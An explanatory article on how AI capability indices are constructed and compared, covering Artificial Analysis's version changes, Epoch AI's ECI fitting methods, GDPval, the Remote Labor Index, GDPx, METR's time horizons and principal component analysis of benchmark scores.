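The main objection to an index with chosen tests is that the series breaks whenever the compiler replaces them. Artificial Analysis has done so often. After version 4.0, it released eight further versions in under a year:

| Version | Introduced in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience and CritPt; removed three older tests; four categories of 25% |
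| 4.1 | June | Upgraded three tests; removed IFBench as saturated; raised the weight of the category for agents to 34% |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three tests; updated a fourth |
| 4.2 | September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond as saturated |
| 4.3 | September | Added AutomationBench-AA in place of a customer-service test; moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 4.3.1, 4.3.2 | September | New judges, then a new way of fitting Elo ratings |
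| 5.0 | October | Added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science; revised three tests; removed three; returned to four categories of 25% |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded CritPt |

The three tests removed in January were MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited them in their marketing. None of the ten tests in version 4.0 remains in its original form, but four remain in revised versions, with a combined weight of 45%.

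Claude Opus 4.8's scores show how large the breaks between versions can be. On May 28, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model a score of 61.4 under version 4.0. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it at 56 under version 4.1. *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*, the Portuguese edition of the firm's page on the model, later listed it at 42, probably under version 4.3.2. Its score fell by nearly a third in about five months because the tests had become harder.

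Replacing a test on which a model scores 90% with one on which it scores 30%, at a weight of 10%, lowers the model's index by six points. Even a change of graders has some effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the August update moved most models by less than a point but raised Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points, more than enough to affect rankings near the top.

Plotting the announced scores therefore gives a misleading trend. The blogger datamager pointed out that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in mid-2026, although the best models had clearly improved in between. The top score also fell from 63 in August 2026 to 58 in October, when the leader was a newer model.

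Replacing saturated tests is reasonable for readers who want to choose a model today. Those tests can't help them, so keeping them for continuity would make the index less useful for its main purpose. In September, Artificial Analysis explained that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but had changed course because the frontier was moving so quickly. When it introduces a new version, it also rescores the models it lists, so readers can compare current entries on the same tests.

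A revision can leave the gap between closely matched models almost unchanged. Opus 4.8 was 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 under version 4.0 and one point ahead under 4.1, although both scores fell by about five points. But version 5.0 quadrupled the top model's lead over the best open-weights model, so revisions don't lower every score by the same amount, and no single correction could link the old scores to the new ones.

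Artificial Analysis has dealt with the problem by launching a second index, the Progress Index, alongside version 5.0. It puts models on one scale intended to stay consistent over time. The firm estimates that scale with item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model. Its AI Trends page now uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time and the Intelligence Index to compare the current leaders.

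## One scale inferred from models that took several benchmarks

An index can account for a change of benchmarks if it also estimates how difficult each benchmark is. The ECI, for example, fits one statistical formula to all the available scores at once, which gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same latent scale.

### What the approach offers

A latent scale allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents as one of the index's advantages. A chain of tests and other models must connect the two, much as the SSDF's testers needed chains of programs to connect distant chess computers. When four-fifths of the score matrix is empty, models released years apart often have no other basis for comparison.

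Nobody has to choose weights. A model ranks higher if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each estimate depends on the other, as in Elo ratings, where a chess player's rating depends on the opponents' ratings, which depend on the ratings of their own opponents. A computer can solve for all the unknowns together in both cases. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, nobody sets the difficulties by hand.

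Saturated benchmarks can stay in the data. The ECI launched with GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande among its tests, although all four were already too easy for the best models. A score of 97% on GSM8K is weak evidence of how good a new model is, and it has little effect on the estimate because the logistic curve is nearly flat at that height. GSM8K still clearly separates models from 2023. In a weighted average, it would keep its full share of the index even though it no longer separates the leading models.

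Ho and colleagues used existing scores, and their fit usually takes a few seconds. They included no information about release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in estimated capabilities over time comes from the scores. Unlike a weighted average, the formula predicts a score for every model on every benchmark, including combinations that haven't been tested, so later results can prove it wrong.

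### The formula

Ho and colleagues used the usual logistic curve and gave each benchmark its own slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

In logits, this becomes a simple product:

logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%. Its slope depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most, and the curve is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow curve.

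Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks from the ECI: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but over only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. At that level the formula gives about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so only WeirdML can still measure much further progress.

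### The three-model example, solved by hand

In the earlier example with two tests, the old model scored 50% on the easy test and the new model scored 50% on the hard one. The middle model took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, so that distances on the scale are in logits.

1. The old model's 50% puts it exactly at the difficulty of the easy test. Call this point 0.
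2. A score of 88% has a logit of about 2, so the middle model is at 2.
3. A score of 12% has a logit of about −2, so the hard test is 2 logits above the middle model, at 4.
4. The new model's 50% puts it at the difficulty of the hard test, which is also 4.

The new model is therefore 4 logits above the old one, although they have no test in common. The solution also fills in the two missing scores:

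| Model | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 2% (predicted) |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| New | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 50% |

The same arithmetic corrects the ranking of the three real models, where averaging had put Falcon-180B first and GPT-4 last. With equal slopes, GPT-4 is 2.3 logits above Falcon-180B based on their GSM8K scores, and DeepSeek-R1 is 4.7 logits above GPT-4 based on their OTIS Mock AIME scores. The second gap is sensitive to GPT-4's score of just 1%. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the gap would be 4.0 logits.

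The assumption of equal slopes matters even more. If the hard test in the example has a slope of 2, the middle model's score of 12% puts it one unit below the test, so the hard test and the new model are both at 3. If the slope is 0.5, they are both at 6. All of these solutions match the four known scores perfectly.

To tell them apart, the compiler needs another model that took both tests. Suppose it scores 95% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 3. Its expected score on the hard test is then 50% if that test's slope is 2, 27% if the slope is 1, and 18% if the slope is 0.5. So one shared model is enough to link two tests only if their slopes are already known. Otherwise, the link requires several shared models at different levels of capability.

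### Fixing the zero and the unit

Calling the easy test's difficulty 0 was arbitrary. If it were 100, the middle model would be at 102 and the new one at 104, but every predicted score would stay the same, because the formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the product of slope and that difference unchanged. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and more data cannot solve it.

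Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero point and unit by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so one unit on their scale is one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its high effort setting scores 2.65. The estimates barely changed when they fixed other benchmarks instead. The published ECI uses two models as anchors rather than a benchmark.

### Fitting 1,324 scores

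Epoch AI ran a handful of the 38 benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond. The other scores came from outside sources, which often tested different models in different ways. The oldest benchmark, a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, dates from 2016. SuperGLUE is also included, which puts it on the same scale as later tests. Almost all the models are from 2023 or later, because earlier ones have too few scores for reliable estimates.

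The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope leaves 253 unknowns to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown.

No set of values can match that many scores exactly, so Ho and colleagues used least squares. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard optimization routine then adjusted all of them together to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

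error = actual score − predicted score

The fit also includes regularization, a penalty that grows with the size of the estimates. Without it, a model that got 100% on every test it took would have no finite capability estimate, since raising the estimate would always improve the fit slightly.

A related problem is that small differences in score can greatly change the estimated difficulty of a new, very hard benchmark. Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 2% and 4% on such a test. The curve through those two points has a difficulty of about 4.7. If the second model had scored 5%, the difficulty would be about 4.1, which is lower by nearly two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because most models score near the floor, where the curve is flat.

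### How well the formula predicts scores

R², the usual measure of fit, is here the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. That is good for a formula that describes each model with a single number. But the formula was fitted to the same scores it predicts, which makes predicting them easier. Both averages also leave out the benchmarks with the fewest scores, where the estimates are least certain.

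Ho and colleagues used cross-validation as a harder test, splitting the scores into ten parts and predicting each part from a fit to the other nine. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. An error of that size would be much larger than the gaps between leading models on any one benchmark, but a model's capability estimate is based on several scores, so some of the errors cancel out.

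Some of the prediction errors are systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Averaging over more benchmarks reduces these errors only if the collection has a reasonable balance of coding and image tests. The errors also suggest that a second dimension of ability would improve the fit.

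### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

Epoch AI describes the ECI as using item response theory, and the formula is the same. Educational testing, however, applies the theory to individual questions. Each has its own difficulty and slope, and the logistic curve gives the probability that a test-taker answers it correctly. Ho and colleagues instead treat a whole benchmark as one question with partial credit. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but the fit uses only each model's average score on them.

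They used average scores because only overall scores are published for many benchmarks. This let them cover many more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier projects that applied item response theory to language models. The long time series depends on that coverage.

A drawback of fitting benchmark-level scores is that the results depend on how test creators group their questions. Suppose someone splits a 200-question benchmark into two 100-question tests of similar difficulty. The questions and answers are the same, but the fit now has two scores to match instead of one, so those questions get roughly twice the weight. With question-level data, the split would make no difference. For the same reason, a 16,000-question benchmark gets no more weight than a 198-question one in the least-squares fit. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but choosing which benchmarks to collect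 and how finely to divide them sets the weights indirectly.

An average score also hides how difficulty varies among a benchmark's questions. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −2 and the other half +2, all with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50%. A model with an ability of 1 scores 95% on the easy half and 27% on the hard half, or 61% overall. It would score 73% if every question had a difficulty of 0. A single logistic curve with a lower slope can approximate the scores on the mixed benchmark but can't match them exactly. When a benchmark has two distinct groups of questions, its curve may also have a plateau in the middle, which a logistic curve never has.

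### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Epoch AI kept the ECI's formula but switched to a Bayesian method of fitting it. A least-squares fit gives one best value for each unknown, while a Bayesian fit gives a range of values with a probability for each, based on the data and on assumptions made beforehand, called priors. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) write that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

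| | Ho and colleagues' fit | ECI since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One best value per unknown | A probability distribution per unknown |
| Size of errors | Treated alike on all benchmarks and at all score levels | Varies by benchmark and shrinks near 0% and 100% |
| Restraint on extreme estimates | Penalty on large values | Priors |
| Zero and unit during fitting | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Difficulties add up to 0 and slopes multiply to 1 |
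| Minimum data for a model | Four scores | Four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Error bars | The change in an estimate that makes the fit 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

The old error bars show how sharply the data constrain an estimate, but their 5% threshold does not correspond to a particular probability. A 90% credible interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the method's assumptions. Epoch AI reports the mean of each model's distribution as its ECI, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

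**Noise.** The new method treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If μ is the score that the logistic formula predicts and σ is the benchmark's noise, the distribution is:

score ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), where κ = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

This gives the scores a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). On a benchmark with a σ of 10 percentage points, scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 points when it is 50%, by 4.4 points when it is 95%, and by 2 points when it is 99%. The fit estimates a separate σ for each benchmark, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence than one whose results follow the curve closely.

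The priors are mostly weak. The method starts by treating every capability and difficulty between −50 and 50 on its internal scale as equally likely. Slopes must be positive, so a more capable model is always expected to score higher on every benchmark. The method also uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes usually vary and how much noise is typical, with an initial guess of about 10 points of noise. A benchmark with only a few scores therefore gets a slope and noise level close to those of the others, unless its own scores strongly suggest something else.

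**Sampling.** The distributions have no simple formula, so Epoch AI approximates them with a sampler, a program that steps through combinations of values and visits the more probable ones more often. It runs the sampler as four separate chains, each of which adjusts its settings for 500 steps and then records 1,000 combinations. The unknowns are closely correlated. For example, if a benchmark is harder than previously estimated, the models that did well on it are probably more capable than estimated. Because of these correlations, ordinary sampling would need about 12,000 combinations per chain. Epoch AI measures the correlations in a short pilot run and uses them to make the main run more efficient.

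Every fit has to pass three checks. First, the sampler must produce no divergences, which are numerical failures that suggest it has missed part of the distribution. Second, because successive steps resemble one another, the recorded values for each unknown must be equivalent to at least 400 independent draws. Third, the chains must agree closely enough that R̂, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, is at most 1.01. If a fit fails, Epoch AI reruns it with up to 16,000 draws per chain, and as a last resort returns to the slower method with up to 32,000.

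Runs of this kind of model can reach different solutions. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an outside project that rebuilt an earlier Bayesian version by Barry and extended it to four dimensions. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved some of its forecast dates by months or years. The checks can catch problems like that, but they test only the computation, so a fit can pass them all and still rest on a wrong formula or bad scores.

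Separate intervals are a poor guide to which of two models is better. In September, under the old method, Epoch AI gave o3 an ECI of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, but that doesn't show how likely o3 is to be ahead, because the errors in the two estimates may be related. If both models took a benchmark whose difficulty is overestimated, both estimates will be too high, but the gap between them may be about right. Each draw of the Bayesian sampler contains a capability for both models, so the share of draws in which o3 is ahead gives the probability that it is better. If o3 were ahead in 3,800 of the 4,000 draws, that probability would be 95%.

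### Perfect scores in the Bayesian fit

The beta distribution also gives saturated benchmarks more weight, because it assumes that scores are less noisy near the ceiling. In a least-squares fit, a score of 95% has about 4% as much influence on a model's estimated capability as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. With the beta distribution and 10 points of noise, it has about 25% as much. If the assumption is true, the least-squares fit was discarding useful information. But faulty questions and differences in test setup still affect scores near the ceiling, where they can account for most of the difference between two models.

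The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with 10 points of noise, that score fits best if the model is about 4.4 logits above the benchmark's difficulty. Recording it as 99.99% would raise the best fit to about 4.9 logits. On a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, that half a logit amounts to 6 ECI points. In the full fit, the model's other scores would offset much of this difference, so the effect on a published value should be smaller. The test results give no reason to prefer 99.9% over 99.99%, though. Under least squares, the choice would hardly matter because the two numbers differ by less than a tenth of a percentage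 point.

The new requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% gives some protection by excluding models whose results are nearly all at the extremes. But a qualifying model keeps all its scores, including the perfect ones.

### Why a model's value can change without new results

Epoch AI refits everything whenever it adds data, so new results for one model can change the values of others. In the three-model example, the new model was at 4 when both slopes were assumed to be 1. Suppose a fourth model scores 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Those scores imply that the hard test has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3. The new model's only score is still 50% on the hard test, so it drops from 4 to 3.

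The anchors can also cause a model's score to change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed at 130 and 150 by definition, so they have no error bars. If new results showed that the true gap between them was 5% smaller than Epoch AI had estimated, the published gap would still be 20 points, but every other distance on the scale would grow by about 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 would go from 174 to about 176 without taking another test.

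## Weighting by economic value, and measuring in hours of human work

ECI points and Intelligence Index points have no meaning outside their own scales. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure AI in dollars or hours.

### The case for an outside unit

An employer learns more from knowing that a model completes 40% of a set of paid freelance projects than from a six-point gain on an index. The index gain doesn't show how much of the firm's work the model could take over.

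Prices also leave less of the weighting to the judgment of whoever compiles the index. In a consumer price index, statisticians weight bread and haircuts by how much people spend on each. Nordhaus wanted similar weights for computer benchmarks.

Measuring tasks in hours of human work could also help link benchmarks over time. The ECI needs models that took both the old tests and the new ones. If testers record how long people need for every task, those times can link the tests instead. People can attempt tasks from any period, and their abilities change little from year to year.

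Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that testing models on valuable work can give an earlier indication of AI's abilities than figures on adoption and growth. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so those figures will reflect AI's abilities only after a delay.

### How value weights work

A value-weighted index is an average in which each task is weighted by its share of the total dollar value of all the tasks. A task's value can be the price a client paid for it, or the hours it takes multiplied by an hourly wage. For a whole occupation, the value can be the total pay of everyone who works in it.

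The following example uses real US pay totals from the GDPval paper and invented success rates for two models:

| Occupation | Total pay | Wage weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $239.18 billion | 62.5% | 60% | 45% |
| Accountants and auditors | $135.44 billion | 35.4% | 50% | 50% |
| Editors | $8.18 billion | 2.1% | 40% | 70% |
| **Index with equal weights** | | | 50% | 55% |
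| **Index with wage weights** | | | 56% | 47% |

Model B is five points ahead with equal weights and nine points behind with wage weights. It leads by 30 points in editing, which makes up a third of the first index but only a fiftieth of the second.

### GDPval

To build GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay among those where GPT-4o classified at least 60% of the work as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. The main results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

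Experts in the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and unlabeled deliverables from a model and a person, then rank the deliverables or call a tie. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its deliverables judged at least as good as the human ones. Two experts assessing the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when just one of them calls a tie.

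Economic value determines which occupations are in GDPval, but it doesn't affect the headline score. The five tasks for software developers count as much as the five for concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a dollar value for every task, so a weighted score would be possible, but it would be noisier. The median public task is worth $175 and the most valuable is worth $4,114, so the most valuable task would count as much as 23 typical ones.

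The value of a task also differs greatly from the money a model saves on it. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times faster than the experts and at 1/474 of the cost. But someone has to check the result, which took experts 109 minutes on average, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. With checking and rework included, trying GPT-5 once first was only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than not using it.

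OpenAI says the benchmark has no upper limit, because testers could replace the human deliverables with those of ever stronger models. Artificial Analysis (2026) already compares models with one another on the 220 public tasks, in a version called GDPval-AA. This keeps the test useful for ranking models, but it no longer compares them with human work, which was the attraction of the original.

### The Remote Labor Index

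*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used actual prices instead of wage estimates. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, any input files, the professional's finished work, and the time and money it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

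Three evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because almost all the AI work failed. Two graders who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI work became more complex.

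The automation rate counts every project equally, but the paper also reports the total price of the projects each agent completed, which is a true value-weighted measure. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 had a higher automation rate than GPT-5, 2.1% to 1.7%, but earned less, $858 to $1,180. The reversal in the worked example can therefore happen with real data, although here Grok 4 completed only five projects and GPT-5 only four.

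Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Some of the increase up to July came from better test conditions. The center gave the agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticize drafts. It also set a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which is not far below the $200 that the median client paid a person. These changes make the score a better estimate of what AI can do now but make the trend harder to interpret.

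The center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people had given it 6.3%. In a long series, a change of graders could therefore almost triple a score without any progress in AI.

### GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. Despite the benchmark's name, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the most capable models. They therefore chose 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialist partners helped make the 206 tasks.

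GDPx appears to be closer to an index with chosen weights than to a value-weighted one. Expected revenue guided the choice of domains, so its commercial rationale depends on a forecast, and the result is a percentage score rather than a sum of wages or prices. A domain with high expected revenue also doesn't necessarily influence the ranking. At launch, nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks, so those two domains did almost nothing to separate the models.

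By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also published a second leaderboard that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended), because safety filters block some models from attempting tasks in those domains. They think either version is defensible. A customer gets nothing from a refused task, so an index of economic value should count it as a failure. But the model may well be able to do the task, which matters to someone following AI capabilities.

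### METR's time horizon

METR uses human working time as the scale itself, so it doesn't need to put a price on anything. Its method has three steps:

1. People attempt each task under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
2. The AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
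3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and β is the slope of the curve. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR uses the ECI's formula but replaces the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Because the difficulties come from human times, METR can fit each AI model separately, and results for a new model don't change the values of older ones.

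Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 60% on a six-hour task. To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, the formula is:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This gives about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. A "12-hour" model is therefore far from dependable on 12-hour tasks. The hours also measure how long people need, and the model may finish much sooner.

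In March 2026, METR ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, with a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Developers have since released several stronger models. The test suite was already running short of hard tasks. Its roughly 230 tasks ranged from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the estimate for a leading model depends heavily on the exact shape of the fitted curve.

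One of METR's researchers tried a range of other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of tasks mattered more, often changing a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and the researcher considered it the most important source of uncertainty. Leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

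Better performance can also lower a model's 50% horizon. When the researcher changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, but the researcher couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

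The method still uses weights. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a family with one task. Other researchers might reasonably weight every family equally.

A more basic problem is that longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as human completion time rose. Current models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do fairly quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours. The center concluded that time horizons suit specific domains such as coding better than the varied work in its index. Human hours can therefore link old and new coding tests, but they are a poor scale for comparing coding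 with music.

### When AI changes the price

A problem with value weights is that prices fall once AI can do the work. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a literature review whose cost drops from $2,000 to $2, after which people commission one before every project. If a firm that used to buy 10 reviews a year now buys 1,000, it gets 100 times as many, but its spending drops from $20,000 to $2,000. An index weighted by current spending would then give this ability less weight as AI mastered it.

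The obvious reply is to keep the original prices. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of all the projects using the cheapest successful method for each) / (cost if people do them all)

If an AI agent completes a $200 project for $50, the $143,991 bundle becomes $150 cheaper, and autoflation rises by about 0.1 percentage points. Falling prices then count as progress instead of reducing the weights.

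But a fixed bundle goes out of date. It leaves out work that became worthwhile only after AI made it cheap, like most of those 1,000 reviews. Price statisticians replace aging baskets and join the old series to the new one over a period when they have prices for both. An AI index would need the same kind of overlap, so fixed prices only postpone the linking problem.

### Work that is hard to grade

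Both benchmarks favor work that can be delivered as a file and judged by a stranger. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index started with 64 categories of freelance work, excluded 21 before collecting any projects, and ended up with projects in 23. The excluded categories include search engine optimization, whose results take time to appear, and tutoring, which requires contact with the client.

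Wage weights can make this bias worse. Registered nurses, one of GDPval's 44 occupations, earn $323 billion in total and would account for more than a tenth of a wage-weighted version of the index. Yet employers pay nurses largely for physical care, and the test covers only their paperwork. Counting only the part of each occupation's pay that corresponds to the tested tasks could reduce the bias, but that part would have to be estimated.

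These benchmarks are still more like paid work than exam questions are. The average completion time of projects in the Remote Labor Index also matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. That supports using the index to measure performance on freelance projects with digital deliverables, but a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

### Abilities that matter because of risk

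Some abilities matter mainly for the harm they could do. Few people are paid to design pathogens, so an index weighted by wages would give that ability almost no weight, however dangerous it became. Current prices also provide little information about the value of an ability that nobody has yet.

A related gap exists even for ordinary work, because the GDPval cost analysis ignores the expense of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues note. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's losses to the human expert as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. That is at most about 1.8% of all its deliverables. If each such mistake cost $20,000, the expected loss would be at most about $360 per task, roughly what it costs to have a person do the work.

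The compiler of an index could subtract expected losses from a task's value, which would work where companies or insurers have records of past mistakes. Rare disasters have no such records, so the result would depend almost entirely on the compiler's guess about their probability and cost. Time horizons avoid the pricing problem, since a dangerous task can have a human completion time even if nobody would pay for it. But they place an hour of dangerous work at the same point on the scale as an hour of harmless work.

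## The case for several scores instead of one

A single-number index can give the same score to models with quite different strengths. Some researchers therefore favor publishing separate scores for different abilities. How much this would help readers depends on how often models do well in one area but not in another, and benchmark scores provide a good deal of evidence about how often that happens.

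### What one number hides

Under the ECI's formula, a more capable model should score higher on every benchmark, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one model can be better than another at coding and worse at tasks with images. People fit the formula even less well. Most people score near 100% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single score can rank people against those models correctly on both benchmarks.

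Models with similar preference ratings can also differ in their skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316. Under the Elo formula, voters would prefer the first about 51% of the time, yet the two models had clearly different profiles across eight skills. Someone choosing a model to read long legal documents would learn more from the profiles than from the ratings.

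### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how far a table of scores can be compressed. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If the first component captures nearly all the variation, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table.

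The link with correlations is simple in an idealized case. If k benchmarks have equal spreads and every pair has the same correlation r, which is zero or positive, then:

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, the first component's share of the variance is 82%. With no correlation, it is 8% for 12 benchmarks and 20% for five. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that benchmarks correlate strongly, and it doesn't explain why they do. Shares from studies with different numbers of benchmarks also aren't strictly comparable.

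Random data also produce components of various sizes, so researchers often use parallel analysis. This method runs the same calculation on random tables of the same shape and keeps only the components larger than nearly all those from the random tables.

### Most scores move together

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, using only pairs with at least five models in common. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The method notes swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) A benchmark therefore predicts model rankings only a little better for other benchmarks in its category than for those outside it.

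Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of models. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only a year of releases.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham ran a PCA on the ECI's data. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it works much like a plain average.

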